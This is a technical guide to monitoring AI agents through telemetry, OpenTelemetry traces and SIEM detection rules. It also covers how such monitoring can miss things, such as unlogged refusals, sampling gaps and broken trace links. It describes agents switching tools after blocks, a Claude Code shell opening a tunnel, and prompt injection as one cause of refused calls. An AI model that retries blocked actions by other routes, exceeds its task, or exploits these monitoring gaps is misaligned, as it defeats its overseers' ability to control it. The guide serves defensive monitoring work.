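# Detecting anomalous AI agent behaviour from telemetry: rate-based triggers, first-time tool calls and trace auditing

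## What agents do, what they log and what an alert is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, over several steps. A tool is any function or service outside the model, such as a file reader, a database or an email account, and each request the agent makes to a tool is a tool call. Chatbots may use tools too, but *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes agents as more independent, since an agent runs in a loop and works out for itself how to reach a goal, while a chatbot mostly responds to what a user has just asked.

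The software around an agent records which model it called, which tools it used and which requests the system refused. Such records are called telemetry. Security teams search them for unusual behaviour, such as an agent making far more calls than it did last week or using a tool for the first time. This may mean that somebody has hijacked the agent, but far more often the agent just had an odd task to do.

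*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public collection of agent logs. It covers 635,886 runs of coding agents on GitHub, with 28.5 million tool calls. Reading, searching and editing files made up 40% of the calls, and shell commands another 37%. Nearly all the runs come from one product, GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, so the figures describe coding and may not apply well to agents that answer customers or pay invoices.

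### One session and its log

A session is all the steps an agent takes on one task, from request to end. In an invented example, a company tests its software every night. At 03:12 the tests fail, and the failure automatically sends an agent a request to find out why. Failed automated workflows like this one started 1.9% of the GitHub sessions that Richards and colleagues collected.

The model reads the request and returns three tool calls at once. The first opens the test log, and the second runs a shell command that lists recent changes to the code. The third tries to fetch an outside supplier's status page to check whether the supplier is down, but the company's permission settings block it. The agent then calls the model again and writes its report from the two results.

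The table shows the log this session might leave. The event names come from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent that can export its events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for producing and moving telemetry. The timings come from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 43 developers working with two coding agents. The median time was 5.7 seconds for the model to produce its output and 0.3 seconds for a tool call.

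| Time | Event | Tool | Some of what it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 03:12:04.0 | user_prompt | | length of the request |
| 03:12:09.7 | api_request | | model name, tokens, duration |
| 03:12:09.7 | tool_decision | Read | accept |
| 03:12:09.7 | tool_decision | Bash | accept |
| 03:12:09.7 | tool_decision | WebFetch | reject, source "config" |
| 03:12:10.0 | tool_result | Read | success, duration |
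| 03:12:10.0 | tool_result | Bash | success, duration |
| 03:12:15.7 | api_request | | model name, tokens, duration |

The refused call produces one log line, while the other two produce two each. Claude Code logs a decision event whenever a tool call is approved or refused, but logs a result event only after a tool has run, so a team that collects only result events will never see a refusal. The label "config" means the software decided without asking a person. It covers company policy, personal settings and an automatic classifier, among other things, and no field identifies the rule or setting that refused the call.

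By default, Claude Code's log also omits a tool call's arguments, such as the web address or shell command, and records only the length of the request. An administrator can turn on logging of the arguments, but the log will then include any secrets they contain. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that investigators need the model's complete inputs to reconstruct an incident, but warns that such logs may contain personal information.

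Identifiers on each event link the log lines, but the meaning of "session" varies. Richards and colleagues use it for one run on one task, as above. Zhu and colleagues use it for a whole conversation, which may hold many requests. Claude Code's session identifier can also span many prompts, and a second identifier marks the events that belong to one prompt. A limit of 50 tool calls per session would therefore have very different effects under the two definitions. Zhu and colleagues counted an average of 101 calls per conversation but 10.8 per request. The per-request average is also misleading, because half of all requests led to two calls or fewer, while the busiest 1% led to 113 or more.

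Some observers cannot group an agent's events. A company that supplies only the model sees separate requests, and Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports no reliable way to join its API customers' requests into sessions. The company that runs the agent is better placed to group them, if its records survive. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists what an agent should log, including permission checks, credential use and network requests, and finds that most agents write to a simple file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

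### From log to alert

Security teams send these events to a SIEM (security information and event management) system, where they store logs and run detection rules. Anthropic states that Claude Code emits only the raw events and that customers' own systems must handle anomaly detection and alerting.

A detection rule is a stored query that runs on a schedule or over a live stream. *About detection rules* explains that Elastic's product creates an alert when events meet a rule's criteria. An analyst then has to look at the alert. Elastic's *Choose the right rule type* describes seven kinds of rule, two of which match the most obvious ways an agent can stand out. A rate-based trigger, which Elastic calls a threshold rule, fires when a count of events reaches a limit. A first-time rule, which Elastic calls a "new terms" rule, fires when a value or combination of values has not appeared in a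 set period of past data.

Suppose the company with the failed tests runs one of each. Its rate-based trigger fires at five refused calls from the same agent within ten minutes, so the single refusal at 03:12 does not set it off. Its first-time rule fires when an agent requests a tool it has not requested in the past 30 days. If this agent has never tried to fetch a web page before, the analyst gets an alert.

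Those 30 days are the rule's history window. A rule's grouping key is the set of fields used to group events when counting them or checking past activity. The rate-based trigger uses the agent's name, and the first-time rule uses the agent's name plus the tool's name. If the company dropped the agent's name from the first-time rule, the rule would miss an agent's first page fetch whenever another agent had fetched a page in the previous 30 days.

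A key can also fail because the log lacks the detail it needs. Companies often connect agents to their own systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface for external tools. By default, Claude Code logs every tool on a user-configured MCP server under the same name, "mcp_tool". The payroll database and the lunch menu then look like one tool, so a first-time rule keyed on the tool name can fire only once for both.

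A rule's baseline is the record or model of past behaviour with which it compares new behaviour. It can be as crude as a list of the tools each agent has used. Baselines can shift for reasons unrelated to agents. Over two weeks in late 2025, 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions in the GitHub data were requests for code review, a type that hardly appears at other times. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded these reviews as agent sessions and then stopped. If so, a rule based on session volume could have raised an alert because of the change in recording.

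An alert that points to something harmful is a true positive, and one that points to something harmless is a false positive. The 03:12 alert is a false positive even though the rule did exactly what its author wrote. Two measures of such errors are easy to confuse:

- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a rule flags. It takes in every harmless session, including the thousands that no analyst will ever open.
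- Precision is the share of alerts that point to something harmful. It takes in only the pile on the analyst's desk.

A rule can have a very low false-positive rate and still produce alerts that are nearly all false. This happens when the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is tiny.

### Why rules written for people misfire on agents

Many detection rules predate agents and rest on assumptions about staff. People keep regular hours. Activity at 3 am may be a warning sign in an employee's account and means nothing in an agent's, as a security officer at the vendor Exabeam points out in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*. He adds that an agent may call dozens of services within seconds as part of one ordinary job. (Exabeam has an interest in the conclusion that companies need better behavioural analytics.)

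In Zhu and colleagues' recordings, the median wait for a person's next message was 1.4 minutes, compared with 0.3 seconds for a tool call. Waiting for people took up 92% of session time, largely because developers left some sessions open for hours or days. An agent that works alongside a person is therefore idle for long stretches and then very busy, so rules designed for human typing or steadily running scripts don't suit it.

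Agents also choose their own steps, and change them when something gets in the way. The best evidence of how this affects existing rules is Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026), which examines a week of June 2026 data from the company's security software on Windows machines. In one case, OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, was trying to install Python from the official site. It tried to download the installer with certutil, a Windows utility that intruders often abuse for this purpose, and a rule blocked it. The agent tried variations for ten minutes, then switched to a second utility that intruders also abuse, and another rule blocked that. Switching tools after a block used to help analysts tell a live intruder from a simple script.

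Rules for detecting credential theft accounted for the largest share of the blocks that Sophos traced to agents, 56% by number of machines. Many of these blocks came from a browser automation add-on that decrypts stored browser data, as password thieves do. Another rule, more than five years old, matches a style of formatting that attackers once used to disguise commands, and agents now happen to write commands in a similar style.

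It is harder to say how often this happens, because Sophos reports shares of blocks over a single week but not how many sessions ran without triggering a rule. Nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from those figures. Sophos also does not call all the activity safe. It could not establish why Cursor, another coding agent, tried to place a script in a Windows startup folder, and it would keep some rules active regardless of who or what triggers them. Its software monitors programs on a machine rather than the agent's own event log, which would give a rule different fields to work with.

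Exempting agents from the rules would trade false positives for missed anomalies. Sharad, in *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, written for the SIEM vendor Splunk, warns that judging agents by human standards risks a flood of false positives, while treating them as plain automation risks missing the real anomaly. A case from Elastic shows what an exemption might hide. On one Mac, command shells running under Claude Code opened a tunnel to the internet and installed a startup item. Claude Code looked trustworthy because it carried its vendor's signature and developers use it all day, but the activity of the shells looked like an intrusion.

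*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that systems commonly log an agent's action on a user's behalf as if the user had taken it. Claude Code's events likewise carry the identity of the developer who started it, because the agent has no separate account. A baseline of that developer's activity therefore mixes the developer's actions with the agent's, which may include many commands run while the developer was away.

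### One line in the log, several causes

The refused web request at 03:12 came from ordinary work. The same line could have come about in at least four other ways:

- An outsider planted an instruction in the text of the failure message, and the model followed it. This is a manipulated agent.
- Somebody stole the credential that starts the agent and sent it a request of their own.
- An employee with every right to use the agent asked it to send company code to a private site.
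- Nobody asked the agent to look outside the company, and it exceeded its task.

In each case the default log shows a WebFetch call that the settings refused. Security people use the word "probe" for an attempt to find out what can be reached, whatever the motive, and a refused call is a typical example. Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ similarly says in IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent* that an outsider working through an agent may behave much like a company's own agent pushing against its limits. He advises looking at what happened before and after the attempt. For the 03:12 alert, that would mean checking who or what sent the request and whether the agent then tried another way out.

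### An invented fleet

How much trouble a rule causes depends on how much activity it covers, and published figures seldom give both. The calculations from here on therefore use an invented fleet of 200 agents, each making 40 tool calls an hour around the clock, spread over 100 sessions a day. Together they make 200 × 40 × 24 = 192,000 tool calls and run 200 × 100 = 20,000 sessions every day.

That comes to 9.6 calls per session, close to the 10.8 per request that Zhu and colleagues measured and far below the average of 45.6 in the GitHub data. The fleet's activity is also steadier than a real fleet's. Excluding the burst of code reviews in late 2025, daily agent sessions on GitHub peaked at about 3,000 in early April 2026 and fell to about 840 by September.

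We assume that one of the fleet's 20,000 daily sessions is harmful. We chose this rate to make harm rare, and it is not based on any survey of real agents.

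## Recording an agent's run as an OpenTelemetry trace

The log of the 03:12 session lists eight events chronologically. An analyst has to compare timestamps to work out that the second model call used the results of the two tools. A trace stores more of the run's structure, using one span for each operation, and each span points to the operation that contains it.

### The 03:12 session, span by span

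When the failed tests start the agent, the software around it generates a trace ID of 32 hexadecimal digits. Every span in the run includes this trace ID, its own 16-digit ID and the ID of its parent span. The table shortens the span IDs and uses invented names for the agent and the model.

| Span ID | Parent | Name | Kind | Start | Duration | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | none | invoke_agent test-triage | INTERNAL | 03:12:04.0 | 11.7 s | unset |
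| b1 | a1 | chat example-model | CLIENT | 03:12:04.0 | 5.7 s | unset |
| c1 | a1 | execute_tool Read | INTERNAL | 03:12:09.7 | 0.3 s | unset |
| c2 | a1 | execute_tool Bash | INTERNAL | 03:12:09.7 | 0.3 s | unset |
| c3 | a1 | execute_tool WebFetch | INTERNAL | 03:12:09.7 | 0.0 s | error |
| b2 | a1 | chat example-model | CLIENT | 03:12:10.0 | 5.7 s | unset |

Span a1 has no parent, so it is the root of the trace, and it covers the whole run. The other five spans' durations add up to 12.0 seconds, more than the root's 11.7, because the file read and the shell command ran at the same time.

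The kind shows whether an operation communicated with another program. CLIENT marks a request to an outside service, which in this trace is the model supplier's service, and INTERNAL marks work inside the agent's own process. SERVER, which does not occur in this trace, marks the receiving end of a request. An "unset" status means only that no software recorded an error.

All five child spans sit directly under a1, so the parent field does not show which model call triggered which tool call. A tool span can carry the ID of the model's request, but the matching ID is in the model's reply, which most software leaves out of the trace by default. Without that reply, the analyst has to compare timestamps.

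The refused web request is the least certain row in the table. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* describes a span for the execution of a tool, but this tool never ran. The document defines no operation for a permission check and no standard error value for a refusal. Developers may therefore record a refusal as an error span like c3, with a custom error type such as "permission_denied", or not record it at all. A team that wants to count refused calls should first trigger a real refusal and check what telemetry it produces.

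Real traces are usually bigger than this one. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) injected faults into five multi-agent applications, where a run typically produced tens to a few hundred spans. Their tracing software recorded the decisions of guardrails, which are checks that block forbidden requests, in separate spans. But when the researchers forced a guardrail to let a forbidden request through, its span recorded "pass", as it would for a permitted request. The language models they asked to diagnose single traces hardly ever caught this fault.

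### Which fields a detector can rely on

OpenTelemetry publishes agreed names for spans and their fields, which it calls semantic conventions. The generative-AI conventions supply the operation names in the table above: invoke_agent for a run of an agent, chat for a call to a model and execute_tool for a tool call. The fields on a span are its attributes, and each has one of four requirement levels:

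- Required: the software must always supply it.
- Conditionally required: the software must supply it when a condition holds, often simply that the value is available.
- Recommended: the software should supply it unless there is a reason not to.
- Opt-in: the software supplies it only if a user turns it on.

The next table gives the levels for model, tool and agent spans. Those for agent spans come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. The levels apply to version 1.40.0. A dash means the conventions do not list the attribute for that span.

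| Attribute | invoke_agent | chat | execute_tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | required | required | required |
| gen_ai.agent.name, .id, .version | conditionally required | – | – |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | conditionally required | conditionally required | – |
| gen_ai.tool.name | – | – | recommended |
| gen_ai.tool.type | – | – | recommended if available |
| gen_ai.tool.call.id | – | – | recommended if available |
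| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments, .result | – | – | opt-in |
| gen_ai.input.messages, gen_ai.output.messages | opt-in | opt-in | – |
| error.type | if there was an error | if there was an error | if there was an error |

The first-time rule at the company with the failed tests groups tool calls by agent name and tool name, but in this layout the tool's name is on the tool span and the agent's name is on its parent. A rule that examines one span at a time cannot group by both, so the team has to join each tool span to its parent beforehand or copy the agent's name onto every span.

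Honeycomb, which sells software for analysing traces, asks customers to put the agent's name and the conversation ID on all agent spans. A span without an agent name appears in its timeline under "Unknown". Claude Code sets the conversation ID and the tool name but not the agent name, so Honeycomb supplies a configuration that adds it before the spans arrive. If a team's rules identify agents by this name and the team skips the configuration, the rules treat its whole fleet as a single agent called "Unknown". The first-time rule then doesn't fire when an agent first calls a tool that any of the other 200 agents has already used.

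The tool type records whether a tool is a function that the client program runs, an extension that calls outside services from the agent's side, or a data store. It is of limited use because a function that reads the lunch menu has the same type as one that changes salaries. TinyFish points out that the agent attributes identify the software that ran but not who authorised it to act.

### What disappears without content

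By default, software that follows the conventions leaves out the model's instructions, inputs and outputs, along with the arguments and results of tool calls, because this content can be sensitive and large. Zhang and colleagues show a span of 13,802 characters, of which 12,012 are an agent's output.

Without content, the 03:12 trace shows that a shell command ran for 0.3 seconds. Listing recent code changes and copying a password file to another server could both produce that span. More than a third of all calls in the GitHub data were shell commands, and a rule could not distinguish them without content. It could still count calls or detect a new tool name, but it could not separate a web address the agent visits every night from one it has never visited.

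Turning off the capture of tool arguments does not remove them from a trace if message capture stays on. The input to the second chat span contains the conversation so far, including the arguments and results of earlier tool calls. Someone could wrongly assume that the secrets are gone, but the captured messages can also help an investigator. The first chat span's output would contain all three of the model's tool requests, so the trace would still include the refused web request even if the agent's software wrote no span for it.

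For production systems that handle sensitive data or a lot of telemetry, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting a reference to it on the span. Analysts can then search the spans while a smaller group has access to the prompts. The conventions still list a common format for these references as unfinished work, so one vendor's software may not find content that another's stored.

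### Versions and current status

OpenTelemetry set up a working group for generative AI in April 2024. Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* lists what changed from version 1.37 to 1.41, and every one of those releases touched these conventions. The changes most likely to affect a detection rule are these:

| Version | Change |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | gen_ai.provider.name replaces gen_ai.system; three attributes replace the separate event for each chat message |
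| 1.38 | details of tool definitions and tool calls |
| 1.39 | conventions for MCP |
| 1.40 | spans for retrieving documents; the agent version attribute |
| 1.41 | the name of a tool span must include the tool's name; a new operation, invoke_workflow; separate definitions for remote and local agents |
| 1.42 | the generative-AI and MCP definitions move to their own repository |

The official pages for version 1.40.0, as they stood in April 2026, labelled the conventions "Development", meaning that names and structures could still change. The new repository still carried that label and had no official release as of 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). That article appears on the site of TrueFoundry, a vendor that sells products built on the conventions and would have little reason to play down their maturity. Business Tech Navigator's June report that the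 working group had released a stable specification in the new repository is therefore wrong, or at best very premature.

OpenTelemetry's site confirms only the move. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* states that the old page is no longer maintained, and the attribute list in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has "Moved" in the column that normally shows each attribute's stability. The June report may have wrongly described the opening of a new repository as a release.

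A security team may have agents in one fleet that use different versions of OpenTelemetry's naming conventions. Software that used version 1.36 or earlier should keep its old names by default, and switches to the latest ones only when an administrator sets an environment variable. One agent can therefore record its model supplier under `gen_ai.system` while another records the same supplier under `gen_ai.provider.name`. A rule that searches for only one of these names will miss the other agent's spans without producing an error message.

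Upgrades can cause the opposite problem. Suppose a library names every tool span "execute_tool", and an upgrade adds the tool's name, as version 1.41 requires. A first-time rule keyed on the agent and the span name would then fire the first time each agent used each tool after the upgrade. If each of the 200 agents in the hypothetical fleet used eight tools, that would produce 1,600 alerts even though the agents' behaviour hadn't changed.

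### Passing the trace from one program to the next

Spans from two programs belong to one trace only if the first program passes its trace ID and span ID to the second, usually in a short text value called traceparent. An example from the Model Context Protocol documentation is 00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01. The first two digits are the format version. Next come the trace ID and the ID of the calling span, and the 01 at the end means the caller is recording this trace.

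On the web, this value normally travels in an HTTP request header. MCP messages carry it in their own `_meta` field, because an MCP server may run on the same machine as the agent and communicate with it through a local pipe, which has no HTTP headers. OpenObserve notes that `_meta` therefore works for both local and remote servers. Cole's *Meta Field Propagation Conventions* proposes the same field for the Agent Client Protocol, which client programs use to send requests to agents.

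Honeycomb advises that when one agent calls another, the caller should write the invoke_agent span and the called agent should record its model and tool calls under its own name. Otherwise the two agents' work is hard to tell apart in the timeline.

Suppose the 03:12 agent also asks an MCP server for the history of earlier builds. If the server reads the traceparent value, its span joins the agent's trace. If not, the server starts a trace of its own:

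```
Link intact: one trace
invoke_agent test-triage (INTERNAL)
└── tools/call query-builds (CLIENT)
    └── tools/call query-builds (SERVER)

Link broken: two traces
invoke_agent test-triage (INTERNAL)
└── tools/call query-builds (CLIENT)

tools/call query-builds (SERVER), no parent
```

Links can break where software doesn't handle the value automatically. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*, the official MCP toolkit for Ruby passes the value through unchanged but does not depend on OpenTelemetry, so the developer has to connect the two. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, has to patch the internals of version 1 of MCP's Python package to read the value on the server, while version 2 passes it on without a patch.

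A parentless server span can also be a warning sign, because someone who stole a credential and called the build server directly, without going through an agent, would leave one. If half of a company's links are already broken by ordinary faults, that call will be hard to spot. If a span has a parent ID that matches nothing in the store, the link worked, but the parent span never arrived or somebody deleted it.

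Rejoining two halves by time is unreliable. The invented fleet makes 192,000 tool calls a day, or 2.2 a second, so a two-second window contains four or five on average. Greptime's sample span also carries an MCP session ID and a request number, which an analyst can use to match the halves exactly if both sides record them.

When the link is intact, one MCP call produces both a client span and a server span. A rule that counts every span containing the tool's name will count the call twice, so five refused calls could look like ten.

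### Three places to collect

The obvious place to record a trace is the agent's own process, but activity can also be recorded elsewhere. Many companies send tool calls through a gateway, a server that checks each request and forwards it to the tool. Security software on the host, the machine that runs the agent, can record the programs that start, the files they open and the connections they make.

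| What happened | Agent's own process | Tool gateway | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent called a model | model, tokens, duration | nothing, unless model traffic also passes through it | a network connection |
| The agent's settings refused the web request | visible if the software records refusals | nothing, because the request never left the agent | nothing |
| The agent ran a shell command | one Bash call, with the command if arguments are on | nothing | every program that the command started |
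| The agent called a remote MCP tool | tool name, with arguments if switched on | tool name and full request, including calls that the gateway refused | a network connection, usually encrypted |
| A stolen credential reached the tool from another machine | nothing | the request, if the tool accepts calls only through the gateway | nothing on the agent's machine |

The fullest record of the blocked Python installation that Sophos described would be on the host. A trace without arguments would show only a series of shell calls. However, the host records a program and a user account, which may not be enough to identify the agent session that started the program.

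The agent's process is the best source of information on sessions and refusals, but anyone who controls that process can stop it recording. A gateway or host monitor under separate control would keep working. However, the agent's own telemetry is the only source for the 03:12 refusal.

A team that can maintain two collection points will get the most from combining the agent's process with whichever other point covers the agent's riskiest tools. That would be the host for a coding agent that works mostly in the shell, or the gateway for an agent that pays invoices through MCP.

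### Sampling

Traces cost money to store, so teams often keep only a share of them. The simplest method is head sampling, in which the software randomly chooses whether to keep a trace as its root span starts, then passes the decision to other programs in the final digits of traceparent. In the 03:12 session, the software decides at 03:12:04.0, 5.7 seconds before the model chooses its tools, so it cannot favour runs that later turn out to be unusual.

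Suppose the company keeps 10% of traces. A tool that an agent uses once then has a 10% chance of appearing in the records. If the agent uses it in n separate traces, the chance that at least one is kept is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. For that chance to reach 90%, 0.9ⁿ must be at most 0.1. Since ln 0.1 / ln 0.9 ≈ 21.9, that takes 22 traces.

| Separate traces in which the agent used the tool | Chance that the records show the tool at all |
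|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 22 | 90% |
| 44 | 99% |

The traces have to be separate because the software keeps or drops each one whole. An agent that calls a new tool 22 times in one session still has a 90% chance of leaving no record of those calls.

Sampling 10% of sessions still gives good estimates of large counts. It keeps about 2,000 of the fleet's 20,000 daily sessions, and multiplying their tool calls by ten estimates the total. If every session made 9.6 calls, the standard error would be about 4,100 calls, or 2% of the 192,000 total. Real sessions vary in length, which makes the error larger, but a doubling of the fleet's activity would still be obvious.

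Scaling up sampled counts cannot recover a tool that is missing from the records. When 10% of traces are kept, a first-time rule misses a single use of a new tool 90% of the time. If the agent keeps using the tool, the alert comes on the tenth use on average. The rule also raises false alarms, because its baseline has the same gaps. If an agent has used a tool in ten separate traces over the past 30 days, the chance that none of them was kept is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. That is also the chance that the rule will wrongly flag the tool as new if the next use is kept.

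Sampling also makes small counts unreliable. The company's rate-based trigger fires at five refused calls within ten minutes. The chance of keeping all five is 10% if they occur in one session, but one in 100,000 if they occur in five separate sessions. Lowering the limit to match the sampling rate would not help, since a tenth of five is half a refused call.

Tail sampling decides whether to keep a trace after it has finished, so it can keep every run that contains an error or a call to a rare tool. The collector has to hold all the spans until then, which is hard when a session stays open for days, as some that Zhu and colleagues recorded did. It also needs its own list of the tools each agent has used to recognise a new one.

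It would be cheaper for the company to sample its full traces for debugging and send the SIEM a short record of every tool call, with the time, agent, session, tool and outcome. Zhang and colleagues condensed their 13,802-character span into a line of 245 characters. At that length, a day of the fleet's tool calls would take about 47 megabytes.

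## Turning logged events into a detection rule

A SIEM full of tool calls raises no alerts until somebody writes detection rules or switches on the vendor's. Microsoft's *Create custom analytics rules for agent anomaly detection* argues that a company with agents needs both. The ready-made rules in Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, detect known attack patterns. Normal behaviour differs between companies, so each one has to write its own rules to detect unusual behaviour. Microsoft's examples are an agent that calls services outside its normal hours, a sudden jump in one agent's use of tokens (the units of text that a model processes) and an agent that queries a data source for the first time.

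The hours in the first example are that agent's normal working hours. The agent logged at 03:12 works at night because the tests run at night, so a 2 pm start might be the unusual event.

### State the behaviour, then choose the rule type

"Alert on suspicious agents" is too vague to turn into a query. The company with the failed tests could instead write "an agent keeps requesting things that its settings forbid", which it can detect by counting refused calls. The wording largely determines the type of rule, because each type checks for something different.

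| Question | Rule type | Example | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did this exact event happen? | exact match | a personal account creates an agent | the same event under an identity that the rule leaves out |
| Did it happen too often? | threshold | a user makes more than three denied requests for one model | requests spread over several models |
| Is it new? | first-time | an agent calls a tool it has not used for 14 days | harmful use of a familiar tool |
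| Did these events happen in this order? | sequence | an access key lists the available models, then calls one within 15 minutes | a call after 16 minutes |
| Does it differ from the usual pattern? | statistical model | an agent's mix of tools departs from its 14-day baseline | a change slow enough to shift the baseline |

The threshold and sequence examples come from two Elastic rules, *AWS Bedrock Detected Multiple Attempts to use Denied Models* (2024) and *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* (2026), respectively. The first-time example is *Foundry - Agent invoking a tool for the first time*, from KQL Search's public collection of queries for Microsoft's products. The comparison of tool mixes is also from KQL Search.

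The sequence rule targets thieves who run models at a victim's expense, but Elastic expects false positives from developers trying the service for the first time, who may also list the models and then call one.

With a statistical model, the team does not have to define the pattern. Microsoft describes rules that monitor behaviour for a period, set a baseline and then flag whatever exceeds it. If an intruder is already active during that period, the baseline will include their activity. An exact-match rule is easier to check and explain, so it is the better choice whenever one log record is enough to identify the behaviour.

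### An exact-match rule in full

Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Agent Created by IAM User or Root* (2026) covers Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models and agents. An intruder in a company's Amazon account could create an agent there to send data out or to keep a foothold. The rule searches CloudTrail, Amazon's log of requests to its cloud services, for a record that meets four conditions:

- The service is Bedrock.
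- The action is CreateAgent.
- The request succeeded.
- The requester is an IAM user, meaning a named account with its own credentials, or root, the owner of the whole account.

Elastic excludes "assumed roles", the temporary identities used by deployment software and staff with single sign-on, from its rule. Customers use these roles in such varied ways that including them would cause widespread false positives. An intruder who steals a temporary identity can therefore create an agent without triggering the rule.

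Elastic lists one false positive, a developer or administrator who creates an agent with personal credentials, and describes this as the activity the rule is meant to detect. The developer's record and the intruder's may look the same, so an analyst has to check whether the person is a known developer and whether the agent belongs to a known project. Every new agent produces an alert at a company where developers routinely work this way, but the rule could go months without an alert where only deployment software creates agents, and an alert there would deserve a quick response.

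### Find the fields in the SIEM

The refusal rule needs to know which agent made a call, when, with which tool, in which session and whether the settings refused it. KQL Search's *Agent - Tool error / retry storm* reads such details from a Sentinel table called AppDependencies, where the OpenTelemetry attributes sit inside a single column, Properties. Microsoft also defines a common table for agent events from different products. The closest matches are these:

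| What the rule needs | Trace attribute | Column in the common table |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | gen_ai.agent.id, gen_ai.agent.name | SrcAgentId, SrcAgentName |
| Tool | gen_ai.tool.name | ToolName |
| Session | gen_ai.conversation.id | EventSessionId |
| Refusal | error.type | EventOriginalErrorType |
| User | no generative-AI attribute | ActorUserId |

A record can be valid in the common table and still be useless to the rule. Microsoft recommends but does not require the agent's name and ID, makes the tool's name optional and sets no fixed list of event types, so two products may label the same kind of call differently. The table also has no dedicated column for a parent span, so a team that needs the links between spans has to keep them in a catch-all column.

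Some agents' records go to other tables. Microsoft documents an agent whose tool calls go to customEvents, so a rule that reads only AppDependencies would miss them all.

A mapping that works today can fail after an upgrade because field names and values can change. In OpenTelemetry's conventions, the input token count moved from `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` to `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, so a rule that looks for a jump in tokens under the old name would find only blanks and never fire. The supplier value `xai` also became `x_ai`, so a filter on the old value no longer matches.

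Microsoft's *Create a custom analytics rule from scratch* recommends a function that supplies a blank value when a column is missing, because the query might otherwise fail. But without an error, the team may not notice that a column has been renamed. A safer query reads both the old and new column names, uses whichever contains a value, and counts the records in which both are blank.

### Choose a grouping key

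The company's rate-based trigger has so far grouped refusals by the agent's name. Grouping them by the agent's ID is better because, according to Microsoft Tech Community, the ID stays the same when somebody renames the agent. The software usually generates this ID automatically, so the company should restart an agent and check that its ID doesn't change.

Agents without names need a separate check because a first-time rule treats them all as one agent. The first-time query from KQL Search labels them "unknown-agent" in the alert, but the label does not separate their histories. A daily count of tool calls without an agent name or ID would reveal the problem before it hid anything important.

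Companies also run several agents under one service account. If the refusal rule groups by account, five agents with one refusal each will trigger it, even though no agent kept trying. Grouping by agent ID prevents this, but the alert should still show the account, because someone who steals the account's credential can use it without sending an agent ID.

A grouping key can also be too narrow. Elastic's denied-model rule counts separately for each combination of user, model and Amazon account. A user who tries ten forbidden models three times each makes 30 denied requests, but no count exceeds three. The retry-storm query from KQL Search groups by conversation and tool, and requires eight failures that make up at least half the calls, so an agent that tries eight forbidden tools once each will not trigger it.

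### Write the query and schedule it

Suppose the company has copied each agent's name and ID onto its tool spans and records every refusal with the error type "permission_denied". In Sentinel's query language, KQL, the refusal rule could look like this:

```
AppDependencies
| where TimeGenerated > ago(10m)
| extend AgentId = tostring(Properties["gen_ai.agent.id"])
| extend Error = tostring(Properties["error.type"])
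| where Error == "permission_denied"
| summarize Refusals = count() by AgentId
| where Refusals >= 5
```

The query takes the last ten minutes of records, keeps the refusals, counts them for each agent and returns one row for every agent with at least five. (How to choose the five and the ten minutes is a matter for the next section.)

Sentinel has a separate alert threshold, which applies to the number of rows a query returns. The right setting is "greater than 0", because entering 5 there as well would prevent an alert until more than five agents had each reached five refusals.

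By default, Sentinel also puts all the rows from a run into one alert. The company can instead choose one alert per row, up to 150 alerts. If a faulty settings update blocked all 200 agents in the invented fleet, the first 149 would get their own alerts and the 150th alert would summarise the whole set.

A rule's timing depends on how often the query runs and how far back it looks. In a scheduled Sentinel rule, Microsoft allows between five minutes and 14 days for each, and the interval between runs cannot be longer than the look-back period. Microsoft's first-time rule uses 30 days of history, so it would not fit into a single scheduled Sentinel query.

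A scheduled rule can miss events that arrive late. Microsoft's *Handle ingestion delay in scheduled analytics rules* illustrates this with a rule that runs every five minutes and looks back five minutes. If a refusal happens at 03:14 and reaches the SIEM at 03:16, the 03:15 run is too early to find it, and the 03:20 run covers only events from 03:15 onwards.

A seven-minute look-back would catch this refusal at 03:20, but any event from 03:14 that arrived on time would then match twice. To prevent these duplicates, Microsoft suggests extending the look-back and matching only events that arrived within the last five minutes. That works for single events but can make a count too low. If three refusals arrive before the 03:15 run and two arrive after it, neither run counts all five. Overlapping windows work better for a counting rule, and Sentinel can group the repeated alerts into one incident.

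Sentinel runs scheduled rules five minutes late to allow for short delays, but agent spans can arrive much later than that. OpenTelemetry software normally sends a span after the operation ends, so the span for a 20-minute shell command arrives at least 20 minutes after the command started. If the SIEM dates spans by their start time, a rule with a ten-minute look-back will never include that span.

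Microsoft Tech Community suggests measuring the 95th and 99th percentiles of the delay for each source. Even a look-back that covers the 99th-percentile delay could miss up to 1% of events, or 1,920 of the fleet's 192,000 daily tool calls.

### Replay the rule on stored logs

The company should test the rule on past data before switching it on. Elastic's *Validate and test rules* recommends a preview over 7 to 14 days, long enough to include weekdays and weekends. The company then checks whether the rule finds known bad activity, such as an earlier security exercise, and whether any results are plainly legitimate. If the preview returns nothing, the data may never have arrived.

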